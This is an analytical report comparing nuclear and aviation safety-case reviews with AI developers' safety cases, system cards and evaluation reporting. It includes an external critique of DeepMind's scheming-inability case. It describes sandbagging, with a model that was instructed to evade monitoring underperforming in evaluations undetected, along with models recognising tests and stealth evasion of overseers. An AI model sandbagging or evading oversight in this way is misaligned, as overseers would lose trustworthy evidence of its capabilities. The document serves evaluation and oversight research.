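Holtec, an American company, asked for only the first two steps for its SMR-300 reactor. The second step began in August 2024, and the regulators published their findings in March 2026. Modern Power Systems reported that they had covered 21 topics and found no fundamental shortfalls. Holtec and its partners want to build the reactor at Cottam in Nottinghamshire but have not asked for the third step.

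The headline of the Environment Agency's announcement, *Holtec’s SMR-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*, is easy to misread because nobody has assessed the design in detail. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor also completed the process, in 2017, but it received full confirmation after a detailed assessment. In its formal findings, *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300*, the Environment Agency says its conclusions are subject to such an assessment and reserves the right to identify further concerns. The detailed work would include everything in a register of commitments and assumptions that Holtec has to keep, so whoever builds the reactor will inherit a list of the remaining work.

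When an AI developer's safety argument is described as reviewed by outsiders, readers also need to know whether the reviewers examined the claims, the evidence or both, which is rarely clear from the headline.

### A safety case for a waste repository with no site

Radioactive Waste Management, the body then responsible for burying Britain's most hazardous nuclear waste, published an even less complete safety case in 2017, before anyone had chosen a site for the underground repository. The case covered three types of rock found in Britain, with illustrative designs for each. The regulators reviewed it at the organisation's request and published the results in the Environment Agency's *Pre-application advice and scrutiny of Radioactive Waste Management Limited* (2018).

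The regulators decided that the document was "not a safety case in the conventional sense", because it described how the organisation intended to make a safety case once it had a site. They said this approach would be inappropriate for a real site and asked the organisation to make that clear to wider audiences. They concluded only that they had found nothing fundamental that would prevent the organisation from developing an adequate case. They based no regulatory decision on the review.

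The Environment Agency and ONR raised three Regulatory Issues and two Regulatory Observations and made 38 recommendations, even though the repository did not yet have a site. The labels had slightly different meanings from those in a reactor assessment. The organisation had to resolve the issues by a set date, but might not be able to resolve the observations fully until it had a site. For example, the lack of a fire protection strategy was an issue because the organisation could start on one before it knew where the repository would be. If it waited, it might miss the chance to reduce the danger of fire through the design.

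The regulators also found inconsistencies and gaps in the argument. The organisation claimed that its containers for the hottest waste would perform very well, but said that it could not, for the foreseeable future, endorse any proposals for packaging such waste. If an author won't act on a claim, reviewers have reason to doubt that the author believes it as firmly as the document suggests. The organisation also assumed that a slow nuclear chain reaction could not begin in the buried waste until 100,000 years after closure, but didn't explain why one couldn't start earlier, even though some containers could fail much sooner.

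The regulators also complained that the summary of the environmental case presented the evidence in favour of the repository but didn't discuss important assumptions with poor support. The plans for further work on operational safety had no dates. The organisation also hadn't identified which parts of the case it would reuse for a real site, so the regulators couldn't be sure their conclusions would last. Similarly, if an AI developer adapts a general safety argument for each new model without marking which parts will stay the same, reviewers may have to start again every time.

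The Environment Agency and ONR warned readers not to take their silence on any part of the case as "tacit acceptance or endorsement". They had checked only a few selected lines of reasoning and had not followed all the evidence into the supporting documents.

Repeating the review showed which gaps the organisation could close. The regulators had made 57 recommendations about a 2010 version of the safety case, and by 2018 they saw reasonable progress on most of them. Progress was slower mainly on those the organisation needed a site to address.

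### The American rule on leaving information for later

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can issue a construction permit for a reactor before the design is complete if it makes four findings set out in its regulations (10 CFR 50.35). First, the applicant has described the design, including its main safety features. Second, any missing information "can reasonably be left for later consideration", and the applicant will supply it in a final safety report. Third, if a safety feature still needs research, the applicant has identified a research programme reasonably designed to answer the open questions. Fourth, there is reasonable assurance that the applicant will answer those questions by the latest planned date for finishing construction, and that the plant can operate at the chosen site without undue risk to the public.

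This is similar to the label that the previous section recommended for open claims, because it requires a description of the gap, a plan for closing it and a deadline. The permit also doesn't approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that and the NRC agrees. Nobody may operate the reactor until the NRC has reviewed the final report. But the owner may have spent billions of dollars by then, which puts pressure on everyone to find the remaining evidence good enough. British regulators reduce this risk by looking for serious problems before construction.

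The NRC requires some safety information before it grants a licence, as Oklo's application shows. In March 2020, the American company applied for a combined licence to build and operate a small reactor called Aurora in Idaho. A combined licence leaves less room for missing information than a construction permit does because it also covers operation. The NRC accepted the application for review and spent many months asking for more information. In January 2022, it denied the application because of significant gaps in the information about possible accidents and about which systems and components were important to safety.

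The NRC's review of Aurora took 22 months and ended without a verdict on the reactor's safety, which is the sort of wasted effort that ONR's first step is meant to avoid. The NRC left Oklo free to apply again. The missing information was near the top of the safety argument, where Oklo needed to establish which accidents could happen. Until reviewers know that, they can't tell which equipment has to prevent those accidents or what evidence about it would be enough, so more test results would not have helped.

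Both countries are trying to speed up their reviews. In May 2025, an executive order required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, with final rules due by November 2026, and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The four findings above are those the NRC required before that revision. In Britain, the Environment Agency is working towards two-year design assessments, about half of the 48 months in ONR's 2024 guidance. World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026) describes a more flexible process and revised guidance from ONR that should help companies write "clearer and more proportionate safety arguments". If the deadlines get shorter but the amount of evidence doesn't shrink, reviewers will have to sample less of it or leave more for later, and sorting open matters will become more important.

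### The Nimrod safety case

The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft lost in 2006 is a clear example of how hazards can be left open. BAE Systems, which wrote most of the safety case, had to list the aircraft's hazards and assess each one. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that when BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, it had left more than 40% of the hazards "open" and more than 30% "unclassified". For many of them, the company recommended only further work.

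The Ministry of Defence team that managed the aircraft and QinetiQ, the company it had hired as an independent adviser, should both have caught this. Haddon-Cave concluded that BAE Systems had given them the misleading impression that the work was complete, and had deliberately not disclosed how many hazards remained open. He also blamed the ministry's team for supervising the work badly, and QinetiQ for supporting approval of the work without reading BAE Systems' reports.

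The hazards were therefore marked as open in the documents, but this protected nobody because the people who approved the safety case didn't look. The aircraft was also allowed to fly while the hazards were open. The ministry's team later dealt with the remaining hazards on what Haddon-Cave considered an inadequate basis. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the loss of the aircraft.

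If BAE Systems had been required to put the number of open and unclassified hazards on the first page, the ministry would have found it hard to treat the work as finished. It would also help if an AI developer's report opened with the number of claims that still lack evidence, which readers could compare with the number in the previous report. Reviewers would be unlikely to miss the count, though it wouldn't show how serious the gaps are.

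### Applying these rules to AI

The nuclear reviews share a few rules that an AI developer or its reviewers could adopt without any new law. The author lists the gaps before the review begins. The argument covers every important danger, even if only briefly, before it goes into detail about any of them. Everyone works from the same fixed version. The reviewers state what they examined and make their conclusion conditional on the evidence still to come. Someone must then check that evidence before the next irreversible step. The regulators rely most on this last rule, which was not followed in the Nimrod case.

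The rule about covering everything would exclude some impressive-looking material. A developer might publish detailed results for the classifiers that stop its model from helping with biological weapons, but nothing about who can use the model without them. This would resemble a submission on a single safety system, which ONR refuses to assess. For example, no test of the classifiers would have revealed the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's coverage.

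ONR's reasons for accepting a gap also apply to AI. A developer can't know before release how millions of people will try to misuse a model, just as a reactor designer can't measure a pump that nobody has installed. It is fair to leave a claim about misuse open if the developer monitors use and commits to acting on what it finds. But a developer can investigate before release whether its testers brought out the model's full ability. If it leaves that claim open, it usually lacked either time or a good method, and ONR would not accept lack of time as a reason.

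The comparison fails first because ONR has more power than a reviewer of an AI safety case. Even ONR relies on the company's cooperation during the assessment, and its inspector notes that Rolls-Royce SMR does not yet have the legal duties of a plant operator. But the company answers ONR's questions because nobody can build the reactor in Britain without a licence from ONR. An AI developer generally needs no such permission to release a model, so a reviewer who finds the argument inadequate can publish that opinion but can't make the developer wait. A conclusion "subject to" later evidence therefore means much less for an AI model, because the developer can usually release the model without providing that evidence.

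The second step of the Rolls-Royce assessment took 16 months, whereas Anthropic gives its outside reviewers 30 days. At the rate Anthropic publishes risk reports, it would release at least two more, and possibly five, during a 16-month review. Reviewers could save time by first examining the parts that change slowly, such as the threat models and testing methods, and then checking only what is new about each model. ONR similarly avoids reassessing aspects of a design that it has already found adequate. For AI models, this would work only if developers reliably identified what had changed.

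The lack of agreed design standards for AI is the hardest difference to overcome. ONR was willing to accept an incomplete case partly because the Rolls-Royce reactor uses a well-established technology that ONR has long experience with, and because the company was using tools and standards that ONR had seen others apply in similar circumstances. When the company promised to complete an analysis with a familiar method, inspectors had good reason to expect a useful answer. AI developers have few methods with such a record. If a developer promises to rule out sandbagging in its next model, for instance, reviewers have to ask whether any known test could do so and whether the developer will run it.

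## How much of an evaluation a system card must report

For most tests, a system card gives a score and a conclusion, for example that the model can't meaningfully help anyone make a biological weapon. Because the conclusion doesn't follow from the score alone, a reader also needs to know what the developer tested, how hard it tried to get the model's best performance, what score would have changed the conclusion, and why the test is a good measure of the real danger.

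### From a score to a conclusion

Readers need to know which version of the model was tested. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. A low biology score for Fable could therefore result from limited knowledge or from refusals to answer. Readers also need a description of the tasks. Recalling a fact about a virus is much easier than working out why an experiment failed, but a card might list both as "biology questions".

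The effort testers put into elicitation can greatly change a result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving each of 20 hacking tasks every time it tries. With one attempt per task, it has a 36% chance of solving none of them, but with ten it will solve about eight on average. Real attackers can usually try more than once, so the second figure is a better measure of the danger. An outsider who doesn't know the number of attempts, the prompts or the tools can't tell whether the model reached its limit or the testers gave up early.

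The developer has to report the score with a margin of error and something to compare it with. A model that gets 60% on a set of laboratory questions is alarming if experts get 30% and much less so if they get 95%. The developer also has to say what score would have changed its conclusion, for the same reason that a threshold has to be precise.

The hardest part is explaining why a test is a good proxy for the real danger. This is easiest when the test covers a skill that any attacker would need. A model that can't break into a small, badly defended practice network is unlikely to break into a bank. A model that does get into the practice network may still fail at the bank, so passing the test doesn't show that the model is dangerous. But the test can no longer reassure people, and the developer needs a harder test or a different argument.

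### A model that solved none of the tasks

Suppose a developer writes that its model "solved none of the tasks" in a test of hacking ability. If there were 20 independent tasks, the model's true success rate on tasks of that kind could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A model with that success rate would fail all 20 tasks about one time in twenty (0.86^20 ≈ 0.05). For *n* tasks, the upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*, so with 300 tasks it is about 1%.

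The developer's sentence would be true in both cases, but an attacker who used the model on 50 similar targets could expect to get into seven of them at a success rate of 14%, and would probably get into none at 1%. A reader who doesn't know the number of tasks can't tell which of these success rates the test has ruled out.

The tasks also have to be independent. If the developer wrote five variations on each of four networks, and a model that fails one variation always fails the other four, the test effectively contains four tasks. The true rate could then be as high as 53%. Running the same 20 tasks 15 times each would produce 300 results, but they would mostly show how consistent the model is on those tasks.

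Even a reader who knows all this can't refute the developer's conclusion unless the developer set a pass mark before the test. Without one, the developer could have dismissed three solved tasks as easy, or ten by pointing out that real networks have better defences. If the developer had promised to treat the model as dangerous after a single success, either result would have refuted its conclusion.

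A pass mark can also be too lenient for the number of tasks. Suppose a success rate of 10% is dangerous. Even under the strictest pass mark, where the developer acts after a single success, a model with exactly that rate has a 12% chance of passing a 20-task test. If the developer acts only after five successes, the chance rises to 96%. A reader can work this out from the number of tasks and the pass mark, without seeing the tasks.

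OpenAI made a claim of this form in its summary of the GPT-5.6 system card. It wrote that two of the models could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits, but that in testing they "were unable to carry out" the work autonomously from end to end. How reassuring this is depends on how many targets the models attacked and how many times they tried.

### The reports of spring 2025

*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) examined what the leading developers were publishing in June 2025. Its main complaint was that companies often reported strong-looking results and then concluded that the model was safe, usually without explaining why.

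OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biological tests of its model o3, which scored close to the ceiling on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain why a model with those results was still below the threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not dangerous in this area and gave its scores on six multiple-choice tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities and that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It published thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what the thresholds meant or which tests it had based its decision on. It also repeatedly noted that Sonnet was less capable than Opus, which doesn't show that Sonnet was safe.

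The cybersecurity sections had similar gaps. OpenAI reasoned that its models could not "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level challenges, but didn't say what score would be sufficient. Its Deep Research system had solved 70% of them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4 generally did better than an earlier model on three simulated networks. The earlier model had already passed two of the three, so readers couldn't tell whether Opus 4 had passed them all. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to support its conclusion, but it also left out its thresholds.

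Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies underestimated their models' capabilities because of poor elicitation. On part of a benchmark for AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Anthropic noted that the scores were not directly comparable but did not explain why. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind's score on its only test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow the model several attempts.

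The charge of poor explanation is stronger than the charge of poor elicitation, because anyone can confirm it by reading the cards. Stein-Perlman says the elicitation examples are cherry-picked, since public information didn't allow a systematic analysis. They show that the error can be enormous, but not how often it is.

A card can also omit a warning that an earlier card included. In the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic wrote that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. In the card for Claude 4, it reported that the new models were below the threshold on those tests but didn't repeat the warning, so only readers who remembered the earlier card would have known to discount the result.

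One commenter replied that very high thresholds might be reasonable. Existing tests didn't require a model to remember things over long periods or keep learning, as real projects do, so the commenter thought a high score might exaggerate the danger. That is a sensible argument about whether a test represents the real threat, and a developer that accepts it could include it in the system card. The same commenter agreed that Anthropic's lack of openness about its reasoning was a problem. Stein-Perlman doubted that test results had much effect on what companies did.

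A month later, OpenAI avoided the difficulty when it released ChatGPT agent. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as having reached the High threshold. A developer that does this no longer has to show that its model is below the threshold, so readers can spend less time on the capability tests but have to examine the safeguards.

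### The STREAM checklist

In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks) but not trials with human participants or attempts by experts to provoke dangerous answers.

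STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat the test is relevant to, how the developer built and graded the test, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for grading. If people graded the answers, the developer should describe the graders and report how often they agreed. If a model did the grading, the developer should say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other automatic graders. Other criteria cover details a reader might not think to ask about, such as how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed.

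Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from that spring, on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements in meetings, occasionally by majority vote. Only one researcher made the first assessment of the Gemini report. They sent their judgements to the companies' safety teams for comment before finalising them. They gave credit for details withheld as sensitive if a third party had vouched for them.

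OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic managed at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. The companies had different strengths, so each could have improved considerably by copying the others. Of the study's 23 criteria, eight were fully satisfied by at least one report, and 16 were at least partly satisfied by at least one.

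No report satisfied the remaining seven criteria. Of these, Reed and colleagues single out an example question, a full account of elicitation, and the results that would have falsified the conclusion. Outsiders need the last two most, because without them they cannot judge whether the model could have done better or say when the developer would have been wrong. Stein-Perlman had reached much the same view by reading the reports without a checklist.

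Some of the missing details would have changed how a reader understood the scores. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so its chart showed modest progress. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of a virology test, in which they had to find every correct answer.

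OpenAI had also used an easier version of that virology test, in which the model picks a single answer. Both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better at solving problems in a virology laboratory. On the harder version, which the test's makers recommended in a paper published after OpenAI's report, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The apparent lack of progress may have come from the question format.

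All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that reasonable people could disagree with some of their scores. The three companies published the reports before STREAM existed, so the scores don't measure compliance. The study probably makes the industry look better than it was in early 2025, because Reed and colleagues chose unusually detailed reports. Some other companies had released no report for their main model, or had included too little about biology to compare.

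A developer could get a full score on STREAM by fully describing a weak test, but the description would at least let readers see that the test was weak.

### Who ran the test

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report describe its context as well as its results, including who the testers were, what they set out to examine, what access and resources they had, how they protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed their work. Most of the existing reports reviewed in the paper left out the testers' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest or their level of access to the model.

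These facts affect how much weight a negative result deserves. If testers found nothing after two days with a model that refused most of their questions, they may have learned only about its refusals. If the developer paid them and could choose not to hire them again, they had a reason to be lenient.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives much of this context. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, received access on 26 October, reported its first findings four days later, received updated versions of the model on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November. The report also lists the configurations SecureBio tested, including one without the separate classifiers that block biological requests and one with no biological safeguards. These details show readers that the testers had a week with the updated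 versions and could study the model's knowledge separately from its refusals.

The report also shows why it matters which version was tested. One of SecureBio's benchmarks consists of requests for help in evading screening. An early variant with the classifiers turned off rarely refused them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A card that reported only the final score would have left out that, for a time, one layer of protection barely worked. The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI knew about the problem when it made the change. To show that the fix works more widely, testers would have to try requests that OpenAI had no chance to prepare for.

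### System cards in the autumn of 2026

Recent system cards address several of the complaints from 2025. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate headings for tests used to assess the High threshold, tests used to assess the Critical threshold, and "additional informational assessments", so readers can tell which results OpenAI relied on. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that Astra did slightly worse than before on the High-level biological tests and made small progress on the Critical-level ones. OpenAI had already placed Astra above the High threshold, so the open question was whether it had reached the Critical threshold, and only the Critical-level tests were relevant to that.

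OpenAI has also become clearer about how much reasoning effort its models use in tests. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound", and tests everyday safety at the lowest settings because most people use those. Both choices are sensible, but "upper bound" is too strong, because someone with better prompts or tools could still get a higher score. OpenAI's earlier card for o3 more accurately described evaluations as a lower bound on what a model might do.

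The treatment of uncertainty has improved as well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for tests in which attackers try to talk the model out of its refusals. An automated attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training wrote half of the prompts, so a high score is less likely to mean that the model had only learned to recognise one attacker's methods. In another test, the model succeeds only if it withstands every one of a given number of attacks. The number of attacks greatly affects the result. On a separate test with malicious instructions hidden in outside material, the defence's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 98% chance of getting through at least once at the old rate and a 19% chance at the new one.

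Developers have made less progress on stating what result would change a conclusion. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which Astra had to run a simulated laboratory project lasting several weeks. OpenAI admits it has no "indicative threshold" yet for a worrying result. The admission is useful because readers then know not to take comfort from the score.

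In another new test, Astra predicts whether experiments will support certain hypotheses. OpenAI reports that the test used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so readers can work out how little it can establish. If a model predicted 15 of the 21 correctly, its true accuracy could be from about 48% to 89%, and it might be doing no better than chance. Results from the same academic may also be related, which would widen the range.

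Anthropic now gives reasons that an expert could in principle refute. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the model below the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons because it shares several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered enough to keep an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below that threshold. This is a better comparison than the one Anthropic made in 2025, when it observed that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, because Anthropic had already judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the threshold. However, it is only as good as that earlier judgement. A biologist who removed the weaknesses with better prompts would have a strong objection, but trying this would require a version without the biological safeguards, which the public doesn't have.

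For automated AI research, Anthropic reported in the same card that its measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development attributable to AI. This is a definite claim about a quantity, and external tests were consistent with it. Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold was based on a forecast, which no test of Opus 5.5 could have confirmed or contradicted. The company has kept using outside testers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the November card, discusses a METR report on the capabilities of Mythos 5.2.

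It has become harder to argue that a test result reflects the real danger, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model, when instructed to evade monitoring, could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. This doesn't show that Astra underperforms without being told to, but it does mean that a capable model could produce both a low score and a clean monitoring record. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 card, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings".

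### Which details are dangerous to publish

Developers have two good reasons to withhold parts of a test. The details could help someone misuse the model, and published questions could end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well from memory. But these reasons don't justify withholding most of the information that outsiders lack.

| Detail | Cost of publishing it | What a developer can publish |
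|---|---|---|
| Numbers of tasks and attempts, scoring method, margin of error, pass mark, human scores | Very little | All of it |
| Questions | Contamination, and sometimes dangerous information | One example, with sensitive parts removed |
| Prompts, tools and other elicitation methods | Possible help to attackers, and loss of commercial secrets | An outline, with an outside reviewer's statement about the rest |
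| Dangerous ideas or methods found during testing | Direct help to attackers | The verdict, and how the testers reached it |

Pass marks are the most valuable of these details for the effort of reporting them. Reed and colleagues accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all its evidence together instead of following a rigid rule. They suggest that, before testing, the developer publish an indicative set of results that would point to a higher risk than it expects. It could still depart from them later, but readers would see this and could ask why.

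Publishing an example question reveals a little more of the test. Anthropic's card for Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions required isolated facts or plans. Anthropic could have published one question without naming the pathogen and then stopped scoring it, which would have kept the other 32 secret. OpenAI had already published redacted examples from one of its biological studies in 2024. If contamination is the only worry, a developer can also use material that nobody has published yet, as OpenAI did with the 21 experimental results.

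Elicitation details are harder to share, because a prompt that draws out a model's full capabilities for a tester may do the same for an attacker. Reed and colleagues recommend giving the full details to an independent third party, who can then state publicly whether the testing followed good practice. The public has to trust that third party, so the statement is more useful if it comes with the facts about access and conflicts of interest that Staufer and colleagues ask for.

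Some findings have to stay secret. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous biological ideas with a version of the model that had no safeguards. Of their findings, it published only the overall verdict, that the model "shows weakness" in thinking up new threats. OpenAI was right not to publish the ideas. It also disclosed that the experts used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate an attacker without specialist knowledge, and Turner reproduces that description. This is enough for a reader to see that the verdict is little evidence of what a trained virologist could get from the model. Readers could weigh the verdict better if they also knew how many hours the experts spent and how many ideas they judged, and neither figure would help an attacker.

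## An outside review from published text: Google DeepMind's scheming case

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an argument that the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. They drew the argument as a diagram, listed their own doubts about it and released their tests. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent three months looking for flaws in the argument and reported on their review in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They worked almost entirely from published text, so their review is a good indication of how much a determined public reader can check.

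### DeepMind's argument

The top claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Two claims support it. The first is that a misaligned model would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm. Its stealth would have to be at top human level, meaning that it could avoid its overseers' notice as well as the most skilled people can. Its situational awareness would have to be at least basic, meaning that it knows and can use facts about its own circumstances, such as how people monitor it. The second claim is that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both abilities at these levels. This argument is attractive because DeepMind doesn't have to prove that the model shares its developers' aims, which is much harder.

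DeepMind supported the requirement for stealth by comparing models with employees. It claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at evading it, and that models would face oversight at least as strong. It cited expert opinion to support the requirement for situational awareness. To show that the model lacked at least one of these abilities, DeepMind ran five stealth tests and eleven situational awareness tests, and compared the model's stealth with that of a few people.

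The safety case only needs the model to lack one of the two abilities, so either set of tests could support it alone. But a model could deliberately underperform on both, so DeepMind can't treat them as independent.

### How the review worked

The six reviewers each worked about one day a week, for a total of roughly four person-months. They knew about safety engineering, machine learning, AI evaluations and governance, but some had never worked on a safety case before. They used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create. Phuong explained what the top claim was meant to cover before the project began, and DeepMind had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers had no access to the model or to internal documents.

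The reviewers began by studying safety-case methods. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down doubts before the group discussed it, so that they wouldn't all follow the first opinion. Next they checked the argument's scope and logic, built a model of the system and worked out how it could cause harm. Some weighed the test results while others looked for counterexamples. Last, they wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that DeepMind had not justified its conclusion. None of the three is an argument that severe harm will happen.

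The first reading was surprisingly productive. The reviewers could already see that the case was incomplete, and their combined notes contained many of the faults that the later steps explained in detail. The more experienced reviewers found more of these faults. When the team reread the notes at the end, it found a few significant points it had not developed. For example, DeepMind had argued about whether the model could scheme but not about whether it tended to.

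### What the published structure exposed

A reader could find some faults just by comparing the diagram with the text. In the abstract, DeepMind wrote that the model was "almost certainly incapable", but the diagram uses the stronger "could not". The text is about harm through scheming, while the top claim in the diagram covers any severe harm, which could include harm from a criminal's misuse of the model or an honest mistake. Barrett and colleagues thought the broad wording was deliberate, because DeepMind was relying on oversight to prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument is partly about how well DeepMind controls the model, which testing the model can't establish.

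The reviewers' best-known objection is to the claim that people under default oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram showed this claim separately, so the reviewers could look for a counterexample and check the evidence, which DeepMind had labelled "threat modelling and examples". They found no threat modelling or examples in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company.

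Barrett and colleagues replied with two incidents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Both incidents happened without exceptional stealth, when people had access to a powerful system and the ordinary controls failed.

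Knight Capital is a poor example because its loss was less than half the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. CrowdStrike exceeds that threshold and refutes the claim as DeepMind worded it, but it was an accident, and DeepMind's paragraph was about sabotage. An accident shows that a disastrous change can get past ordinary controls, but not that a saboteur could choose such a change and rely on getting it through. The reviewers also mention the French bank Société Générale, which lost €4.9 billion in 2008 after a trader built up unauthorised positions. That example is closer because the trader broke the rules on purpose, but he also worked hard to conceal it. DeepMind could narrow its claim to deliberate harm, but it would then have to provide the evidence it promises in its diagram.

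Outsiders could also check the citations. DeepMind cited two works for the view that a model needs situational awareness to cause severe harm. According to the reviewers, the first, a 2022 report by Cotra, supports the idea that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness but doesn't establish how much. The second, by Ngo and colleagues, also discusses ways a model can go wrong without situational awareness, which DeepMind left out.

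DeepMind had described its tests in enough detail for the reviewers to judge each one. They used a five-point scale, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, to grade how well the results distinguished each claim from its opposite.

| Claim | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in a real deployment | Weak |
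| Current models don't reliably show the situationally aware behaviour that DeepMind's tasks measure | Moderate |
| They lack the basic situational awareness that would matter in a real deployment | Weak |

The safety argument depends on the second and fourth claims. Only two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's conclusion much support, and the reviewers counted another two as weak evidence against it. In one of the tests that counted against it, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness were variations on one problem, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that the eleven tests amounted to about three distinct ones. A model that failed three independent tests could have a true success rate as high as 63%, at 95%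 confidence, compared with 24% for a model that failed eleven.

The two reviewers who did the grading found the exercise useful but said that the grades themselves were "not directly useful". The grades are judgements, and another team might well have chosen different ones. But because the reviewers gave reasons for their grade on each test, DeepMind or anyone else can dispute a particular grade.

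DeepMind also made the reviewers' work easier by publishing its own doubts. Of the 20 defeaters the reviewers listed, DeepMind had already raised 10, including that models might act too fast for human overseers, that companies have economic reasons to weaken oversight, and that the human comparison scores were few and noisy. It wrote that these doubts were important but that the case would hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the risk they posed or explain why that risk was acceptable, so readers can't tell how DeepMind weighed them.

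### Gaps the reviewers had to fill

DeepMind's paper does not define severe harm. In another paper from 2025, the company described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide the threshold. Barrett and colleagues replied that a developer still has to state what its own safety case covers. They drew on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance to define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

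This gap weakened the reviewers' criticism. Their best counterexample, the CrowdStrike outage, is severe under the definition they chose, but DeepMind could answer that a day of crashed computers, though expensive, doesn't significantly harm humanity. The reviewers would then have refuted a claim DeepMind never made. DeepMind could have settled whether the outage counts in one sentence.

The reviewers also had to guess whether the system was the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory, monitors and human supervisors. They drew up their own description of the system, with eleven components, and found that DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. This matters to the argument because instructions or stored notes can give a model information about its situation that it didn't work out for itself. A model could therefore fail every test of situational awareness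 and still have the relevant knowledge once it is in use.

DeepMind limited its case to "internal deployment", but didn't say whether that meant DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services for billions of people. The difference affects how strong the evidence has to be. The reviewers considered how bad the harm could be, how many people and systems were exposed to it and how easily someone could stop it. They judged the case to be highly critical, based partly on a guess about the deployment. In aviation or the car industry, a highly critical case would require numerical risk targets and several independent kinds of evidence.

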